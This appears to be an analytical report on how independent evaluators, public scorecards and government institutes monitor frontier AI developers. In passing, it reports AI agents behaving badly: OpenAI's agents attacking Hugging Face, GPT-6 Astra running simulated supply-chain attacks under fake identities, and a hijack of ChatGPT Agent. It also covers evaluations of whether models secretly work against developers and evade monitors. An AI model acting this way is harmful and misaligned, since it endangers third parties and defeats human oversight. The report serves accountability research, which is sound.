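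Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It supplied six METR staff with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. It has also held early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

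OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a fairly specific job, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
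- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and find faults.

METR and Apollo Research will therefore examine training, which OpenAI had excluded from the summer's investigation. The investigators had publicly complained about this, so they may deserve some credit for the change, although the attack also gave OpenAI a good reason to examine its training more closely. Earlier in the year, METR had also tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

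The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with two of the pilots at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| Systems visible | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and transcripts |
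| Internal messages | Unclear | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Contact with staff | Interviews, about 15 in the first assessment | Pre-approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others | Unclear |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
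| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Length | "Ongoing" | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

The information on vetoes comes from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and much of the rest comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic's terms look more generous than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has been clearer about some of its evaluators than others. For example, it is unclear how long SecureBio's work will last and whether SecureBio has the right to publish.

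### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Transluce does not think it has what Altman promised. It said publicly that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had just agreed to the terms and had good reason to present them favourably, so its judgment carries more weight than a rival's or a campaigner's would.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced the company to admit them, but he agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under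 the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

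OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic has said the same. But Altman didn't need such standards to know whether an OpenAI employee can use Slack. A better defence is that a small team can't examine a whole company in six weeks and may learn more by answering one question well. But evaluators often find out which question to ask by talking to staff or reading what they write to each other. Von Arx said of interviews that employees "help you find your blind spots."

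A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research had argued in September that some of the worst risks may arise from such models, long before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company, but the public won't see them.

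Transluce negotiated a right that other monitors should want. It can ask for more access as it works, and although OpenAI can refuse, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. UN experts similarly list the governments that have not answered their requests to visit.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo Research, an evaluator working inside OpenAI, said it may use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

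Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system stopped working for a weekend and nobody investigated. If the evaluator can find the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. OpenAI can confirm the story, correct it, or refuse to comment. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator can't report what the engineer said.

This rule is sensible in that employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes know only part of a story, and a published mistake could do a lot of damage. But an evaluator could guard against mistakes by showing the company a draft and correcting any errors, as UN experts do after visiting a country. OpenAI's rule goes further by giving the company a say over evidence that exists only in someone's memory. Under the same rule, UN experts could not report a prisoner's account of a beating unless the government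 confirmed it or they found other proof.

The rule could also expose the employee. When an evaluator asks OpenAI to confirm a detail that only a few people know, managers may be able to guess who mentioned it, especially if they approved the list of people the evaluator could talk to.

Employees had reason to worry about this. On 9 October, five weeks before announcing the programme, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

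The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge which account is more accurate without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules they were under. A company can reasonably fire someone for leaking secrets, even to a trustworthy evaluator. But colleagues who heard about the firings could easily conclude that it is safer to tell METR as little as possible, whether or not OpenAI intended this. A monitor would then learn less from staff even if the company forbade nothing.

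The list of approved staff might help the engineers on it, who know that the company has agreed to let them talk to evaluators, although not how it will react to everything they say. Someone who has noticed a problem but is not on the list is in a worse position, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss it in any depth. Anthropic's agreement with METR about incidents at Anthropic lets employees share confidential information, which is a better arrangement if managers leave those employees alone afterwards.

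### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and admits that this is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay evaluators. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

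Developers could all pay into one fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, so that no developer could punish a harsh report by hiring a different firm. Accenture has many other clients and could afford to lose Anthropic, but the people at Faculty who do the evaluations might find it harder, since their jobs could depend on the contract. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models it evaluates. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

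METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. METR also uses the free access it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering. This may make METR more dependent on those companies than it appears, because losing access would hurt that work too. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers its computing costs but pays it nothing.

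Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like ordinary contracting. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, which is a good reason to do it, but the public shouldn't treat it as a check on OpenAI.

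### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most substantial report so far from evaluators inside a developer. It dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. This could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

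METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared its estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

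METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny gives METR's results:

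| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure is a problem for the main estimate. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Only the first would weaken the case that progress has doubled.

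METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Mowshowitz said METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the work, since evaluators who change their minds are less likely to have been looking for a particular answer.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

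Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other resources.

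In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

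Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it was misleading about how close the company was to its threshold. METR could tell only because it had the internal version as well as the public report, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators see companies' internal documents.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", apparently the same one. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted report, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it.

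Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on how strictly we read Anthropic's policy. If research is going twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Someone could argue that this falls short of doubling, or that the threshold has been met because AI is plainly the main cause. Anthropic had at least published a definition precise enough to argue about, whereas OpenAI would not share its thresholds for biological and chemical risks when METR reviewed its tests in 2025.

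### What the redactions leave

METR had the same disclosure rights here as in its companion review of Anthropic's risk report, so it could warn readers that most of its best evidence was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

Readers can be fairly confident that METR believes its main conclusions, because it was free to share them and they were not flattering to Anthropic. Readers can also examine the reasoning behind the test scores, but they have to take much of the rest on trust, including one of the most worrying findings. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from increasing further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. He infers that the private case for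 acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." An explanation of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help its competitors do the same, which would increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to remove it, and readers can't tell which mattered more in a given case.

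Cotra had warned in September that nobody can develop proper safety standards while relying on judgments that others can't inspect. METR's disclosure rule doesn't solve that problem, but it stops readers from mistaking the published evidence for the whole case and lets them see how much a developer is asking them to take on trust.

### What Anthropic and legislators did next

Cotra noted that Anthropic stressed in August that it had not yet met its threshold, but by early November said in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" it. This was a disclosure on the five-level scale. METR had been asking questions inside the company between those dates and may have had some influence. But research had probably also sped up further by then, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about anything important.

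That month, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps in that direction. METR deserves little credit for his concern, since in September he had already cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down. But its report gave legislators an outside estimate, so they did not have to rely on the word of a chief executive whose company might benefit from slowing its competitors.

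The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that Congress should demand the full report. Others in the field called for new rules against recursive self-improvement, according to NPR. These proposals could affect Anthropic only if legislators acted on them. But METR had made the subpoena easier to justify by telling Congress that the evidence existed and that Anthropic had withheld most of it from the public.

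## Public scorecards of AI developers

Embedded evaluators can see inside a company, but other monitors work from outside, scoring developers mainly on what they publish and what they choose to say in a survey. These monitors rely on reputation alone, hoping that developers will want to avoid a bad grade or beat a rival. Their scorecards have persuaded companies to publish new information, though some of it disappeared when the next models came out. There is much less evidence that grades have changed safety practices.

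### How the transparency index works

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as whether it has published the size of its model, and give a point for each yes. The questions cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and how people use it. The index measures openness rather than safety, but outsiders can hardly judge a model's safety if its developer publishes nothing about the risks.

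For the first edition, the researchers looked for the answers in public sources and showed each company its scores before publication. All ten companies responded and eight contested some of their scores, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Since 2024, the researchers have asked companies to write their own reports, so a company can earn points by disclosing information it had not previously made public.

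*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 19 questions, and their scores rose by almost 10 points, mostly because of these changes.

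### Why the scores rose and then fell

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed which companies they scored and, in 2025, most of the questions, so the rise and fall may not reflect changes in how open developers were.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
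| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that the index had an effect. The questions were the same as in 2023, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. The information appeared in reports they wrote for the index, so they probably would not have published it otherwise, at least not then. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. But some of the new information was trivial. A company could earn points by confirming that it had not paid people to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also found that developers did best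 on subjects such as their models' capabilities, where disclosure is easy and helps to attract customers.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, changed 36 and left only nine unchanged. They made several questions stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies that appeared in both years lost about 6 points on average, so most of the 17-point drop came from the change in which companies were scored.

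However, part of the decline was real. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much energy it used in training. Each such disclosure covers one model, so a company has to make it again for the next model and may choose not to. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025.

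The index produced many disclosures, the second level on the five-level scale, but a lot of them did not last. Amazon and AI21 Labs are exceptions, since both scored far higher in 2025 than in 2023, despite the stricter questions.

The companies with the highest scores in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds IBM's model into its own services takes on some of the risk if the model goes wrong, so it has a reason to ask how IBM trained it, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't ask. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

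The index may have had a more lasting effect through legislators. Companies disclosed very little about their training data in all three editions. The European Union's AI Act, whose transparency rules drew on the 2023 index, now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. If they comply, the law will have led them to disclose more about their data than three years of low scores did.

### Grades for safety

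The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It publishes the index twice a year and openly aims to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company letter grades in six areas.

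| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades are averages of expert opinion, not the results of an audit. This lets the experts consider whether a policy is good, which a yes-or-no question about disclosure can't do. But another panel might have graded the same companies differently, and a company whose grade falls from C+ to C can't easily tell how to raise it again.

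The index has at least persuaded companies to answer questions. In December 2025, the institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five of the nine companies also answered the next survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not (Axios, 2026, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Those four got the lowest scores. They may have not answered because they had little to report, or the experts may have marked them down for lack of evidence, in which case a company could raise its grade just by filling in the survey.

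It is not clear that any company has adopted a safety policy because of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it could have had many other reasons for the improvements that the experts rewarded.

### Checking companies against their promises

Another approach is to score companies on whether they kept their commitments. In 2023, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments on AI safety, and 16 companies signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these commitments into a rubric and scored each company on what it had made public. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%.

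The study attributed some of the uncertainty in these scores to the White House, which had worded many commitments vaguely and had not arranged for anyone to monitor them. A company with a low score may also have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. For example, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models from theft. The transparency researchers then asked 13 companies about this, and eight now disclose enough to earn the point. The two studies covered different sets of companies, but Wan and colleagues say their index prompted some of these disclosures. Asking companies a specific question seems to have worked better than relying on a vague promise that nobody monitored.

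A drawback of these studies is that they penalise companies for ambitious promises. A developer that promises very little can keep every promise, and one that is about to break a promise can withdraw it first.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed the safety measures the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unusually ambitious commitment.

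Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that Anthropic wanted to respond more flexibly instead of binding itself in advance.

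Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve less than a pause by all of them. But it already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when pausing becomes expensive. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises.

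In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and for outsiders to review them. Outsiders therefore got more information about Anthropic's safety work, but lost the clearest rule for judging that work.

Weakening its pledge did little harm to Anthropic's standing in the safety index. The Future of Life Institute criticised the change, and one of the experts complained of "moving goalposts", but Anthropic still had a C+ in July and still came first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges, so none of its closest rivals looked better.

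### "Not a safe AI company"

The critics tried a more direct approach in November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised the statement on 18 November.

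The statement also accused Anthropic of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in a public post and discussed its reasons.

The signatories included Nobel and Turing prizewinners, but also Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to develop faster (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed four months after the institute's index ranked Anthropic first. Both judgements can be true, since a company can be the best of nine and still be unsafe. But it is much easier for Anthropic to advertise that it ranked first than for its critics to explain what its C+ grade means.

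Protesters also displayed messages against the share sale outside Anthropic's headquarters (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). The sale went ahead, and by 28 November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, although it was losing allies in the safety movement (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The statement might have lowered the share price, but any effect on investors was too small to stop the sale.

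This isn't surprising. A pause would have cost Anthropic revenue, so many investors may have been glad it was no longer committed to one. Customers who cared about safety had no obvious alternative, since every other developer in the safety index had the same grade or a worse one. Staff might be a more promising audience, because Anthropic competes for researchers who care about safety, but there is no good public evidence that the dropped pledge or the statement led many of them to leave.

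### When a ranking works

The best example of a successful ranking is still Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of face-analysis software. Gender Shades compared companies that sold similar products, so each company could see that a rival did better. The researchers tested the software themselves, so a company had to make its software more accurate, at least on the kind of photographs they used, and could not improve its result by publishing a new policy. Fixing the software also cost little compared with pausing the development of a new model.

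A ranking also works only if its readers can act on a bad result. IBM's business customers can choose another supplier, but a member of the public who reads that a developer got a D has few ways to penalise it. Similarly, studies suggest that criticising a government works better when people inside the country, or other governments, also put pressure on it.

Scorecards based on documents are the easiest to satisfy without changing practice. In 2025, all 13 companies in the transparency index earned points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to their models. A company could also earn a point by saying it lacked some piece of information and naming the organisation that had it. IBM, which got the highest score in the index's history, copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. These practices are legitimate, and clear answers are useful, but a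 developer could gain points in all these ways without making its models any safer.

A company can also meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. In 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the nonprofit foundation controlling it would add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, concluded that the appointment met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Christiano may still turn out to be an influential director. A scorecard that only recorded whether the foundation had made the appointment would have given OpenAI full marks.

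## Monitors set up by governments

The private groups that publish scorecards have no official standing, so a developer can ignore their questions. Governments have also set up monitors of AI, including institutes in the UK and the US and scientific panels at the EU and the UN. These monitors can't give orders to developers either. But a government monitor can pass its findings to other public bodies, and in the EU one of those bodies can fine a developer or take its model off the market.

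### How the UK institute gets access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). When the government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says the institute has studied more than 30 leading systems.

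AISI needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on such tests, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute access. Access has improved since then. In November 2026, AISI spent four days testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off, so AISI presumably needed OpenAI's help.

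AISI can evidently publish findings that embarrass a developer. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its simulations. The model invented fake identities and added the code to simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). But developers rarely publish the terms of evaluators' access, so readers can't tell what AISI has agreed to leave out.

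AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' money. However, its parent department also tries to attract AI investment, and the government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. That year the government also renamed the institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and focused it more on security. A government monitor can therefore lose some of its independence to ministers even if no developer pressures it.

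### Safeguards that developers fixed

The clearest examples of AISI's influence are from 2025. According to OpenAI's account of its work with the UK and US institutes, AISI sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by enforcing its policies more strictly or retraining its automated filters. Anthropic said that after government testers found a general way around its filters, it redesigned part of the system instead of only blocking that method.

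The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a similar success. It showed that an attacker could take control of a user's session in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining two security flaws in the product with a trick that hijacked the model. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

These were changes in practice, and the testers probably caused them by reporting specific problems that the companies apparently had not found. The developers are the main source for these accounts, and they benefit from appearing to cooperate with governments. The fixes also required fairly little of the developers. It is much harder to find a case in which a government tester led a developer to change a model's danger rating or hold back a release.

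### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability, Critical, affected a release, but OpenAI gave the rating before AISI published evidence supporting it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

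On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached it, based on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra was the first model to get the rating.

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work at first. It also added monitoring that can stop an agent's unauthorised actions and trained Astra to refuse requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

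The Hugging Face break-in caused some of this caution. After it, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back some larger runs until late August. The rating and the break-in both gave OpenAI reasons to delay, and an outsider can't easily separate their effects.

AISI published its own evidence on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both successful models were Critical.

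This finding can't have caused the September rating. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it, and might have influenced that model's rating. But OpenAI had already rated the model's predecessor Critical, and would have struggled to justify a lower rating for a more capable model.

Independent confirmation is still useful because a developer might exaggerate a model's hacking ability to impress customers, or understate it to avoid paying for safeguards, and AISI has less reason to do either. But Zero Energy had no staff defending it, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so it was an easier target than many of the real systems that OpenAI's definition covers. AISI also ran the test with the safeguards off, so the result shows why OpenAI needed strong safeguards but not whether the ones it built are good enough.

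AISI may have more influence on the organisations that hackers could attack than on OpenAI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences. METR could have published the same finding, but it has no national security agency to turn its results into official advice.

AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models in future (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Until it does, OpenAI gets alarming headlines because it cooperated, and nobody can use the test to compare its models with those of its competitors.

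### An unpublished American framework

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, and CAISI leads the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

In August 2026, the White House met leading developers to discuss a new framework for evaluating their models, but did not publish it. The executive order behind the framework says it is not a mandatory licensing or approval system. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

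The government may have good security reasons for keeping some tests secret, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help people who want to cause harm. CAISI can also get a flaw fixed without telling the public, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. But if outsiders don't know what a developer agreed to do, its reputation can't suffer when it does less. The framework therefore depends almost entirely on how much pressure officials apply in private.

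### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts that has no enforcement power but advises a body that does. That body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity, like the UN's mandate holders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

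The panel's most formal tool is the qualified alert. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which would bring extra obligations for the developer. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons.

After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can use the following powers through the AI Office:

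1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and can appoint members of the panel to do the work.
3. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

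Under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert, so the panel can't force it to act. The Commission might find an alert from its own experts awkward to ignore, but only if the public or the member states knew about it. The Commission can also use its powers without an alert.

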